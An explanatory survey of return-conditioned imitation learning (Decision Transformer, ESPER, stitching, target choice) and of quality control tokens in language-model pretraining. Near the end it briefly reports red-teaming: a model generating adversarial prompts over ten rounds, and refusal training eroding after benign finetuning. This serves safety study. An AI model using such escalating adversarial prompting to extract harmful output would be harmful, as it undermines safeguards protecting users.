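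Ortega and colleagues show the effect with a five-armed machine. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the program treats its own pull of arm 3 as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, by six. A pull that pays nothing should cut those odds to a third. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the program becomes more confident in arm 3 after it fails.

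A program that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs of 20 pulls each. In one run it pulled arm 3 19 times and won five times. A program that used the correct rule ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. These runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains them well.

A Decision Transformer's input also includes its own past actions. Chen and colleagues suggested that this history helps it identify which player it is imitating. If so, an early mistake might lead it to imitate a beginner and make more mistakes.

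The problem is negligible if the model's observations already reveal the hidden fact. A robot that can see the bridge doesn't need to infer anything from the couriers' choices. Otherwise, one solution is to let the model act while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each step. The model trains on the expert's answers but continues from its own actions. With only a fixed set of recordings, nobody can give those answers, and Ortega and colleagues left this case open.

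### Asking for an average instead

The obvious fix for luck that comes after the action is to ask for a return that a kind of behaviour earns on average. Schmidhuber's original proposal already suggested using expected returns in random environments. Kumar and colleagues' advantage labels solve only part of the problem, because they still include any luck that followed the action.

To compute an average, a program has to group attempts that count as the same behaviour. ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, learns this grouping in three stages.

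1. *Cluster the trajectories.* One network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Another tries to predict the actions from the state and the cluster, while a third tries to predict the next state. Training pushes the first network towards clusters that help to predict the actions but don't help to predict the next state.
2. *Average the returns.* A further network learns the average return of each cluster.
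3. *Train the policy.* A Decision Transformer trains as usual, but with the cluster's average as the label instead of the trajectory's own return.

In the choice between 0.9 and the gamble, suppose the program sees the gamble's result as its next state. A cluster of only winning gambles would make that state easy to predict, so the first stage discourages it. Winning and losing gambles end up in the same cluster, with an average of 0.1, while the safe attempts average 0.9. A user who asks for 0.9 gets the safe action, and no cluster has a label of 1.

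The first stage is based on a theorem by Paster and colleagues about policies that remember the whole attempt so far. Such a policy can achieve a requested outcome every time only if knowing that outcome in advance would not help predict the next state, beyond what the attempt so far already reveals. Outcomes that meet this condition depend only on the policy's choices. In a random environment, a return usually does not meet it.

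They tested ESPER on three random tasks, where the best possible average score is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a sure payment of 1 and two losing gambles | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against an imperfect opponent | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Making a 128 tile in the number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Connect Four was a well-designed test of luck. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the data come from a nearly perfect player, who moves first and can therefore force a win. The other half come from a player who drops every piece in the rightmost column and wins only if the opponent fails to block it. Both kinds of win have a return of 1. The paper gives two results for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in its main table and at most 0.2 in the text.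 The lower figure is more plausible because a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. ESPER clearly scored higher than either figure.

On 2048, increasing the data from 5% to all five million steps left the return-conditioned model's performance unchanged, while ESPER's results moved closer to the scores requested. On the nine deterministic walking datasets, ESPER averaged 64 and the Decision Transformer 63, so using ESPER did little harm where luck was not a problem. This fits the theory, since without randomness each trajectory can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

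ESPER depends on a network that can predict the next state reasonably well, and its results vary with how the clustering turns out. It also trains networks against each other, which is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

### Separating choice from chance

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections to ESPER. ESPER accounts for luck in the next state but not in the reward. It also gives two very different behaviours the same label if their average returns match, so the policy may learn a mixture of them.

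They also found an error in its original theorem, which covered policies without memory. Suppose a task has two steps, with the same two choices at each. One cluster contains attempts that repeat the first choice, and the other contains attempts that switch. A policy that can't remember its first choice will pick at random both times, whichever cluster the user asks for. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory, although they report that policies without it work well in practice.

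Yang and colleagues replace the return with a learned description of the future, z, which is a list of numbers. Training has two aims. The description should help to predict the actions in an attempt, and it should satisfy

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict the other. Once we know the history, the state and the action, z must therefore not help to predict the reward or the next state. It can record that the program gambled, but not that it won. Limiting the total information in z doesn't work as well, because a tight limit also removes information about the actions, while a loose one allows z to include information about luck.

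A user can't write down a suitable z, so the program samples many, estimates the average return for each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's example, one action has a 1% chance of a return of 100 and otherwise returns nothing, while another always returns 10. An ordinary return-conditioned model asked for 100 chooses the first action, even though its average return is only 1. The paper's method chooses the second because it compares average returns.

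They prove that if the constraints hold exactly and the networks make no errors, the policy will get, on average, the return predicted for z. This does not make the policy optimal. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions in the data match those the policy will face. The couriers' data break this assumption, because the bridge was always clear when they crossed it. The method would still predict ten minutes for the bridge and choose it, because it corrects for luck but not for delusion.

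Yang and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- *The two-action case that no target could fix.* With 1,000 samples, return conditioning and filtered cloning both chose evenly between the good and bad actions. The new method matched the best possible performance at every level of randomness tested.
- *FrozenLake,* a small icy grid where a step sometimes slips sideways. With fairly good data, the method did about as well as the Decision Transformer. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer was barely better than behaviour cloning, while the new method still learned a reasonable policy.
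- *Simulated robots with added noise.* The method generally beat the Decision Transformer, with the clearest gains on harder robots such as the humanoid.

Both repairs bring back some of the value estimation that return conditioning was supposed to avoid. ESPER learns the average return of each cluster, and Yang and colleagues learn a value for each z. Because these estimates cover whole patterns of behaviour, neither method has to pass values back from state to state. But some part of the system has to average over good and bad luck, and training a policy on the returns of individual attempts doesn't do this.

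### Luck in generated text

A language model's choices fully determine the text of its answer, so a model that repeats the choices behind a successful answer will write the same answer. Luck therefore affects the score mainly through how the answer is rated.

A noisy rating is not necessarily harmful. Suppose raters give a thumbs up or down, and better answers have a higher chance of a thumbs up. If that chance matches the quality of the answer, these are exactly Russo's faithful labels, and the noise only means that the developer needs more of them. (Raters who consistently favour the wrong answers are a different problem.)

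Asking for the top of a scale is riskier. Suppose a careful answer always gets 9 out of 10, while a joke gets 10 from one rater in ten and 1 from the rest. A model asked for a 10 will always tell the joke, just as the program asked for a return of 1 always gambled. Averaging several ratings of the same answer before training would prevent this, because the joke's label would be close to 1.9.

A conversation reintroduces random transitions, since the model doesn't control what the user says next. The same is true when the model runs a search or calls another program. A conversation may have succeeded because the user happened to supply a missing detail, and a model that imitates it may fail if the next user doesn't.

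## Can the model do better than anything in its data?

If the fastest delivery on record took 12 minutes and a user wants a faster one, one option is to ask for 10 minutes and hope that the network has learned enough about how driving affects speed to extend the pattern. Another is to join the good parts of different trips, which is called stitching. If one courier was quick through the centre and slow afterwards, and another was the opposite, a robot that copied the quick half of each trip would be faster than both. Stitching only requires combining behaviour already in the data in a new way.

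### Asking for more than the record contains

Chen and colleagues had some success on the Atari game Seaquest when they asked the Decision Transformer for a higher score than the best recorded episode had earned. They took this as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. However, the Seaquest data were poor, and the model's score was only 2.5% of a professional player's.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested such requests more carefully. They trained the Decision Transformer and Emmons and colleagues' feed-forward network on the three Walker datasets, then varied the target return. On the medium-replay data, where most trajectories have low returns, the feed-forward network's performance peaked near the best recorded return and then collapsed as the target rose further. It did not collapse on the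 two better datasets. The Decision Transformer's performance levelled off on all three.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer looks more robust because the target had little effect on it. The Decision Transformer receives the target as a separate token, so attention can give it very little weight. A feed-forward network takes in the state and the target together and can't easily separate them. To test this, the researchers merged each state and its target into a single token. The altered transformer followed its targets closely, and its performance fell quickly once the targets exceeded the returns in the data.

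Given an impossible target, the model still did roughly what it would have done for a lower one, which is better than collapsing but isn't extrapolation.

The collapse matters because users often want expert performance from data that contain none. When Nguyen and colleagues requested expert returns on all nine walking datasets, the feed-forward network averaged 64.6, compared with the 71.7 that Emmons and colleagues had reported with targets tuned for each task. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, the network scored −0.4, about the same as random actions.

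### Teaching a network to handle impossible requests

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy changes the training in two ways. The first change shows the network good trajectories more often. The program sorts the trajectories into 20 bins by return, and picks bin b for training with probability

P(b) ∝ [f_b / (f_b + λ)] · exp(−(r* − r_b) / κ)

Here f_b is the share of trajectories in the bin, r_b is their average return, and r* is the best return in the data. The exponential favours bins with returns near r*. The constant κ is the gap between r* and the 90th percentile of returns, so a bin whose average return is κ below r* gets about 37% of the weight it would have at r*. The other factor, with λ = 0.01, stops the program from repeating a few excellent trajectories endlessly, but still gives rare bins more weight than their share of the data would. It gives a bin with 0.1% of the trajectories a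 tenth of the weight of a bin with 10%, although the first bin has a hundredth as many.

This scheme adapts one that Kumar and Levine developed in 2020 for design problems, where a model learns from pairs of designs and scores and then generates a design for a high score. Design problems have no sequence of states, so the original scheme weighted single designs instead of whole trajectories.

The second change trains the network directly on excessive requests. For trajectories in the top 5%, the program adds a random amount to the target, raising it to at least the best return in the data. The program still trains the network to predict the recorded actions, so the network learns to respond to an impossible request with actions like those in the best trajectories.

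With both changes, the feed-forward network's average rose by 18%, from 64.6 to 76.5. Almost two-thirds of that gain came from two HalfCheetah datasets on which the original network had collapsed. With only the new weighting, the Decision Transformer's average rose by 8%, from 66.7 to 71.9. That is below the 74.7 that Chen and colleagues originally reported, so some of the improvement may only make up for a weaker baseline.

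Weighting also worked better than filtering. The network scored 53.9 when the researchers kept only the top 10% of the Walker medium-replay data and also trained on excessive requests, and 72.8 when they weighted the trajectories instead of filtering them. In the AntMaze tasks, where the only returns are 0 and 1, training on excessive requests made little difference, but weighting raised the average success rate from 18% to 29%.

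The remedy doesn't rule out real extrapolation. On Qbert and Seaquest, Nguyen and colleagues asked for five times the best return in the data, and their improved network earned much more than that best return. But these were the two games with poor data, where the best recorded attempt was easier to beat, and the network reached only 19% of a professional player's score on Qbert and 1.4% on Seaquest. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether a model can reliably go far beyond good data.

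### When high scores are too rare to learn from

Even when a score is achievable and the task involves no chance, it can be practically impossible to learn how to reach that score from recorded returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that works roughly as follows.

A game lasts H steps. The first action leads to one of two rooms, each with a lever. Each pull earns 1 point in the good room and half a point in the poor room. Any other action ends the earnings. The best plan is to enter the good room and pull the lever every time. The old policy chose the rooms equally often, but its chance of pulling the lever at each step was only 10% in the good room and 50% in the poor one.

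Earning at least 3 points takes three pulls in a row in the good room, which happens on one visit in 1,000. In the poor room it takes six pulls, which happens on one visit in 64. A policy conditioned on earning at least 3 points therefore enters the poor room 94% of the time. Requesting more points makes this worse, until the request exceeds about H/2, the most the poor room can yield in H steps. Only the good room can produce such a score, so the conditioned policy would then choose it. However, the old policy earned that much only about once in 10^(H/2) games. For a game of 20 steps, it would take around ten billion recorded games to expect one example.

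Dynamic programming needs far less data than return conditioning because it learns from single steps rather than from whole trajectories that earned the requested score. A hundred games would almost certainly include a pull of each lever, which is enough to calculate that pulling repeatedly in the good room is best.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation of a point moving on a plane. The point earned 1 for each step inside a goal region and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it. The data came from a random walk, which usually spent more time in the larger ring than in the goal. Hardly any trajectory had a positive return, even though some had crossed the goal. Neither the feed-forward network nor the Decision Transformer achieved positive returns. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, because ordinary trajectories then showed which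 direction was better.

### A stitching example

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that return conditioning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data and no randomness in the task. In a delivery version of their argument, couriers recorded equal numbers of trips from a depot and from a school, and a trip scores 1 if it reaches the customer.

| Recorded trips | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|
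| Half of the trips from the depot | depot → canal | 0 |
| The other half | depot → market → park | 0 |
| All trips from the school | school → market → customer | 1 |

A robot starting at the depot should go to the market and then to the customer. Dynamic programming finds this route easily. It assigns the market a value of 1, because a trip from there can reach the customer, so going from the depot to the market also has a value of 1.

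A return-conditioned policy has no data on how to earn 1 from the depot, because nobody who started there earned 1. If the user asks for 0 instead, the robot goes to the canal half the time and to the market the other half. At the market its target is still 0, so it copies the couriers who went on to the park.

The robot could succeed half the time if someone raised its target to 1 when it reached the market, because the only couriers who earned 1 from there went to the customer. But this wouldn't work for a Decision Transformer that has learned the record accurately. Its input also includes the earlier part of the trip, and every recorded courier who came to the market from the depot went on to the park.

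In practice a network might generalise from the school trips anyway. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a moving point and a wall. In the easier dataset, some trajectories went upwards from the start without reaching the goal, and others reached the goal from the left. The feed-forward network did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the Decision Transformer failed completely, continuing upwards as every trajectory from that start had done.

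The harder dataset added trajectories that went right from the start, and then the feed-forward network failed too. This suggests that the high target hadn't been guiding it before. In the easier dataset, it had copied the usual behaviour until it reached a place where the data showed the way to the goal. One of the dynamic programming methods also struggled with the harder dataset.

### Why more data doesn't solve it

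*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem as one of generalisation. Its analysis is mostly about goals that are places. If several policies produced the data, some pairs of a state and a goal never occur in the same trajectory, although the state and the goal each occur often. The depot and the customer are such a pair, and more trips by the same couriers would never produce it. Supervised learning is guaranteed to work well only on pairs like those in the training data, so a model can fit that data perfectly without learning what to do for this pair.

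This seems to conflict with the respectable scores of conditioned networks in the D4RL mazes, which were supposed to require stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that the start and goal in most test pairs already appear together in a training trajectory. They therefore built new datasets for the same mazes, in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and tested the networks on routes between regions.

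Both the feed-forward network and the Decision Transformer struggled with these routes. In the point-robot mazes, increasing the data tenfold, to 10 million steps, barely improved the Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect. Both networks occasionally succeeded, which Ghugare and colleagues attribute to accidental correlations in the data that led them the right way.

Chen and colleagues had described a more hopeful example. They trained a transformer only on random walks through a small graph, and it produced the shortest paths. At each node, their program generated the highest possible return and then an action to match. But random walks go all over the graph, so the data probably contained many good routes from each node. The example shows that a model can pick out good behaviour from aimless behaviour, but not that it can join trajectories that don't overlap as these walks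 do.

### Is dynamic programming really necessary?

Stitching is simple in the delivery example because both kinds of trip pass through the same market, but real trajectories rarely cross at exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that without a shared state, even dynamic programming depends on the network giving similar values to similar states. If stitching comes largely from this kind of generalisation, other methods might stitch too.

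They tested this in a grid world where a program has to carry boxes to target positions. In one experiment, training tasks moved boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board, while the test required moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, at least one box started on its target during training, but none did during the test. They compared value functions trained by temporal difference learning, a form of dynamic programming, with value functions trained by Monte Carlo learning. Monte Carlo learning uses only the returns that followed each action and never computes one state's value from the next state's value.

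Monte Carlo methods did stitch, especially in the second experiment. Temporal difference learning was slightly better, but network size mattered much more than the choice of method. Neither approach was reliable when the program had to carry several boxes to the opposite quarter. A program might leave one box halfway while moving another, which creates arrangements that never occurred in training.

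These results weaken the claim that stitching requires dynamic programming, but they don't show that return-conditioned imitation can stitch. Every method in the comparison learned a value function and used it to choose actions. They also kept collecting data during training, whereas the methods in Ghugare and colleagues' tests had only a fixed dataset. This difference may be why a larger network helped in one study and not in the other.

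### Changing the labels

If the missing pairs are the problem, a program can try to create them. Ghugare and colleagues do this by relabelling goals across trajectories:

1. Group similar states into clusters before training.
2. Pick a recorded action and a goal that its trajectory later reached.
3. Find a state from the same cluster as that goal, usually in another trajectory.
4. Replace the goal with a place that this other trajectory reached afterwards.

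In the delivery record, a courier drives from the depot to the market, and another trajectory goes from the market to the customer. The program can therefore label the first courier's action as a step towards the customer. The policy then trains as usual, without a value function.

This improved both kinds of network on five of the six new maze datasets. On the four tasks with camera images, it improved the feed-forward network on all four and the Decision Transformer on three. One of these four tasks tested stitching and an unseen target together. Two policies had each collected a different key for a reward of 1, and the user asked for a return of 2. Performance improved by up to a factor of 2.5 across the experiments.

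The method needs a good measure of which states are close together. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be near each other on a map but far apart for a robot that has to go around the wall. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance even when the states were images, which worked surprisingly well but isn't guaranteed to.

Other repairs reintroduce value estimates. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two. The Q-learning Decision Transformer, from Yamagata and colleagues, first learns a value function by dynamic programming and uses it to relabel the returns. In the delivery record, the trips from the depot to the market would get a label of 1 instead of 0, because a better choice at the market would have earned 1. A Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels.

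The Elastic Decision Transformer, from Wu and colleagues, varies how much history the network uses. At the market, it could drop the steps from the depot so that the remaining input matches the successful trips from the school. It estimates the best available return to help decide when to drop earlier steps.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead estimates the probability of reaching the goal and trains the policy to increase it. According to the paper, several earlier fixes, including the Q-learning and Elastic versions, give only a limited ability to stitch.

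### A repair with a proof

Liu and colleagues' own method drops the rule that the target must fall by exactly the reward received. At each state, it sets the target to the highest return that the data contain from that state. In the delivery example, the target is 0 at the depot and 1 at the market, so the robot reaches the customer half the time, which no ordinary target achieves. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, an ideal policy with these targets does at least as well as one with any ordinary target that the data support.

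The robot still goes to the canal half the time, because no recorded trip from the depot earned anything. To fix this, the program relabels each trajectory backwards from its end:

new return-to-go = r + max(best return recorded from the next state, new return-to-go at the next step)

where r is the reward at the current step. After one pass, the action that leads from the depot to the market has a label of 1. The highest return from the depot is now also 1, so the robot always goes to the market and then to the customer. Liu and colleagues prove that H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions, if a task has H steps and no randomness.

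They distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses only returns already in the data or produced by an earlier pass. The difference is fairly small, though, because each pass adds a reward to the best value of the next state, and repeated passes give the same answer as dynamic programming.

With few states, the program can look up the highest return. For larger problems, it has to train a network to estimate it, and the estimate depends on the method. Suppose that 10% of trajectories from some state earned 1 and the rest earned 0. Quantile regression estimates the return that a chosen share of trajectories do not exceed, and with that share set to 95%, it gives 1. Expectile regression, a common alternative based on squared errors, gives 0.68 at the same setting, a return that no trajectory earned.

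The setting also has to suit the data. In a maze where 10% of the trajectories showed the way to the goal, stitching worked with the setting at 95% but failed at 85%. When only 1% showed the way, stitching needed a setting of 99%, and 90% wasn't enough. A developer may not know in advance how rare the useful trajectories are.

On the nine walking datasets, Liu and colleagues tested the feed-forward network with their targets and with three fixed ones. The fixed targets gave average scores between 55 and 58, and the new method averaged 67 with quantile regression. Emmons and colleagues got 71.7 by tuning targets, so the main benefit of the new method may be that nobody has to tune the targets. The Decision Transformer improved only from 74.7 to 76.4.

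The mazes are a harder test of stitching. On two medium-sized AntMaze datasets, the Decision Transformer scored 0, and the new targets raised this to between 1 and 3. When Liu and colleagues added a value function learned by dynamic programming, the score on one of these datasets rose to about 50. QT, an existing method that also uses such a value function, scored 59. These experiments used the basic targets, without the repeated relabelling, so they don't test the stronger theorem.

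Asking for the highest recorded return also makes the method vulnerable to luck, as in the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can approach an arbitrarily bad policy in random environments.

### Which number should the user ask for?

Choosing a target is difficult even without stitching. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a simple rule for choosing targets for the feed-forward network but didn't find one. The best of the targets they tried was 80% of the highest recorded return on the Walker medium data and 100% on the other two Walker datasets. Capping targets at the highest recorded return would avoid some collapses but rule out any extrapolation.

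The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which Lee, Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a different solution. A single network plays dozens of Atari games with very different scoring, so one fixed target would make little sense. The network therefore learns to predict the return as well as the action. When it plays, the program samples a target from the predicted returns, but gives higher returns extra weight:

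P(target = R) ∝ P(R | the game so far) · exp(κR)

where R is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and κ controls how strongly the program favours high returns. Suppose the network predicts a return of 0.1 with probability 50%, 0.5 with probability 45% and 0.9 with probability 5%. With κ = 10, the program asks for 0.9 about 86% of the time and for 0.5 about 14% of the time. It never asks for a return that the network considers impossible. The target can also change during play, since the program samples again as the game develops.

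This avoids most impossible requests, but the weighting favours a rare return just as strongly when it came from luck.

### Making the number matter

A well-chosen target is useful only if the network responds to it. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, requested a range of returns from several variants of the Decision Transformer and found large gaps between the returns requested and achieved. On HalfCheetah, changing the request had almost no effect on the return achieved. Chen and colleagues found a nearly perfect match on HalfCheetah, but with the more varied medium-replay data, which could explain the disagreement.

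Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a value function to check that higher targets lead to better actions. During training, the program gives the network the same situation with two different targets and compares the estimated values of the two predicted actions. If the higher target produces the less valuable action, the program adds a penalty equal to the difference in value. For example, if a target of 80 leads to an action valued at 70 and a target of 90 leads to one valued at 65, the penalty is 5.

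The penalty therefore uses the value function mainly to rank actions. This makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the value estimates than if training pushed every action towards the highest value. Earlier methods that pushed actions this way often scored well, but tended to produce high-return behaviour whatever return the user requested.

The value function can't rank actions at high targets unless it covers better behaviour than the data typically show. The program therefore trains it, again with dynamic programming, on the actions the policy would take if every target were somewhat higher. As the policy improves, these actions improve too, and the value function adjusts to them.

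Yang and Zhang report better scores and closer control on the D4RL tasks. They could also make HalfCheetah run at different requested speeds by changing only the target return, without further training.

They also prove that, if the data cover every action, the ideal policy approaches the one that always takes the action with the highest estimated value as the target becomes extremely high. An impossible request then no longer causes a collapse, but the policy now maximises a learned value function, so its behaviour is only as good as those estimates.

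## How are language models trained on quality and feedback labels?

A language model predicts each piece of text from the text before it, so a developer can add a score by writing it into the text, without changing the network. Such a marker is called a control token. The forerunner of this method was CTRL, a 2019 model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) recounts that CTRL's developers put a code in front of each training document to show, for example, which website it came from. Users could then steer the model by starting their prompt with the code they wanted. Later developers used a judgement of quality instead of the source.

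### From a rated sentence to a control token

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed early test of such labels in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. For example, if the training data include a forum post of three sentences, a classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is offensive. A program then puts "good" before each sentence with a probability below about 0.0006 and "bad" before the others.

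| Sentence | Probability that it is offensive | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| The new library opens on Monday. | 0.0004 | good |
| Only an idiot would pay for it. | 0.93 | bad |
| It has forty desks and a café. | 0.0005 | good |

The model trains on the whole post, including the insult and the tokens. Training minimises

−Σ [log π(cᵢ | earlier text) + log π(xᵢ | earlier text, cᵢ)]

where cᵢ is the token before sentence xᵢ. The second term teaches the model what good and bad sentences look like. The first teaches it to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad.

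To use the model, the program starts the text with "good" and lets the model continue. Because of the first term, the model could produce a "bad" token partway through and then a sentence to match, so the program sets the probability of both tokens to zero. For computer code, where each line has its own token, the program blocks only "bad" and deletes the "good" tokens afterwards.

Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better than CTRL's approach of labelling whole documents. They also left 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved the model's general abilities.

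Korbak (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* that the ideal model learns the distribution of text given that the text is good. This is success conditioning applied to texts instead of actions. If 80% of the training text is good, asking for good text makes no text more than 1.25 times as likely as before, so it mostly removes bad text and does little to promote excellent text. A developer who wants excellent text needs a stricter label.

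### Five ways to use the same ratings

Korbak and colleagues set three tasks: avoiding offensive language, not revealing personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated the text for each task. The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of general text or Python code. They compared ordinary training with five methods that used the ratings:

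- *Conditional training* adds the control tokens.
- *Filtering* drops documents with a low average rating and repeats the rest until the training budget is used up.
- *Unlikelihood training* imitates the good sentences and lowers the probability of every token in the bad ones.
- *Reward-weighted regression* gives each sentence a weight that grows exponentially with its rating.
- *Advantage-weighted regression* does the same after subtracting a value estimate from the rating.

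Text from the ordinary model had an average offensiveness of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conditional training reduced this about 13-fold, to 0.0011. The same classifier rated the training data and the results, so this test would miss any kind of offence that the classifier doesn't recognise.

The researchers measured the loss of general ability by checking how far each model's predictions were from those of a much larger model, GPT-3 or its coding equivalent. Conditional training was the only method with one of the best trade-offs on all three tasks. Filtering gave even better code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on the code and personal information tasks.

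Both weighting methods improved the ratings only slightly and harmed general ability. One reason may be that they still teach the model to write bad sentences. With the setting used for offensive language, reward-weighted regression gave a certainly offensive sentence 37% of the weight of a harmless one.

Conditional training did little harm to performance on general text. The model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage and about as good at language tasks after finetuning (further training on a smaller dataset), though its output was somewhat less varied. On programming problems, it did worse than the ordinary model, and filtering worked at least as well as conditional training.

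The researchers also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output. It did this over ten rounds, with the most successful prompts from each round serving as examples for the next. On offensive language and personal information, the conditionally trained model's average score stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. However, all the models' scores kept rising from round to round with no clear limit, so a control token makes bad output rarer but doesn't prevent a persistent attacker from getting it.

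### Is it better to label from the start?

Developers usually train a model on unlabelled text and correct its behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues tested this approach by adding labels to the training data of ordinary models that were already half or 90% of the way through training. The score for revealing personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Under adversarial prompts, the model with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a model given labels late in training reached after one.

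The models that got labels later also got fewer of them, so this experiment can't separate the effect of early labels from the effect of more labels. Adding unfamiliar tokens to a trained model also disrupted it for about 100 million tokens of training, a third of the shortest correction. But even that correction used about a tenth of the training budget, far more than finetuning normally gets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a brief correction at the end achieves less than labelling all the training data, though it doesn't show why.

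### What other early methods changed

Quark, from 2022, returned to the repeated rounds of training used in upside-down reinforcement learning. A language model writes continuations, a program sorts them by reward into equal-sized groups, and each group gets its own token. The model trains on all the groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It then writes new continuations starting from the top group's token, and the cycle repeats. In a test with prompts that tended to draw toxic text, the share of prompts that did so fell from about half to under 5%, slightly lower than with PPO.

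Chain of Hindsight (2023) expressed ratings in ordinary words. It trained a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one introduced as good and the other as bad, so the model could compare them directly. Human judges preferred the model's summaries and conversations to those of models trained by supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight* (2023) applied hindsight relabelling to text by changing the instruction to match the model's output. If a model was told to answer a question correctly and got it wrong, the program changed the instruction to ask for a wrong answer, which made the attempt a valid training example. On 12 reasoning tasks, this method did about as well as supervised finetuning or better.

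SteerLM, also from 2023, used separate scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. A separate model learned from human ratings to assign these scores, so the developers could label far more text than people had rated. Users could then ask for a helpful answer with a little humour, for example. Judges preferred SteerLM's answers to those of several models trained with reinforcement learning.

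### Quality labels in large models

All of this early work used fairly small models or finetuning. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied quality labels to models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters, at every stage from the beginning of training to finetuning. Cui and colleagues wanted to make the model more capable, whereas Korbak and colleagues had wanted to remove bad behaviour without losing much ability.

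Before training, a judge model reads each document once and rates its style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. The ratings produce an overall label, from "low" to "high", that goes in front of the document. The judge also writes a one- or two-sentence critique, which can replace the label. After training, a user starts the prompt with a label or with the kind of critique that excellent work would receive.

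In one experiment, Cui and colleagues trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and labelled only the maths and code documents, about 15% of the data. The average score over eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7, with school maths rising from 35.8 to 50.2 and one general-knowledge score from 40.4 to 42.7. In other runs, labelled training reached the same level as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less computation, even counting the judge's computation.

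When the prompt left out the label, a model trained with labels did no better than one trained without them. Labels let the user ask for the behaviour associated with the better documents, but this result suggests they don't help the model learn more from its data.

Part of the benefit also comes from the wording of the prompt. In a run that started from a partly trained model, an ordinary model that had never trained with quality labels or critiques averaged 46.8 with labels in its prompts and 49.6 with critiques. Training with labels raised the average to 53.1, and training with critiques raised it to 55.7. Critiques did much better than labels on school maths (59.5 against 41.2) but worse on a harder maths test (46.5 against 51.6). The training data included practice questions from the school maths test, so scores on that test are less informative.

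The results were more mixed for a model that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Further training on labelled code raised its score on one programming test from 59 to 70, about ten points more than training on unlabelled code did. On another programming test, the labelled version scored lower, at 55.3 compared with 60.0 for the unlabelled one. Further training on maths documents lowered the school maths score from 92.1 to 87.5 with labels and to 78.3 without them.

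Gains were also smaller in finetuning, between 0.8 and 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues suggest that finetuning data are already so carefully selected that there is little difference left for labels to mark. On one of these datasets, they had the judge compare pairs of documents instead of rating each one separately, which added another 0.7 points.

Their main comparisons are with ordinary training rather than filtering. In the robot experiments, cloning the best trajectories often matched conditioning, so it is still unclear how much of the improvement a developer could get by dropping the worst documents.

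### Labels that warn

A label can also mark what the model should avoid. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful documents, with the tags equal to 5% of the text, and never put it in safe ones. A model trained this way predicts the tag where text is turning harmful, so the tag's probability can be used to detect harmful text. During generation, the program keeps several candidate continuations. At each step, it discards the half with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most likely of the rest.

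They tested the tag along with other changes to the data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. All versions then had the same kind of finetuning, including examples of refusing harmful requests, and at that point almost none of them complied with such requests. But after a little more finetuning on harmless maths problems, large differences appeared:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
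|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus texts on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is another case where bad examples are useful as long as they are labeled as bad.

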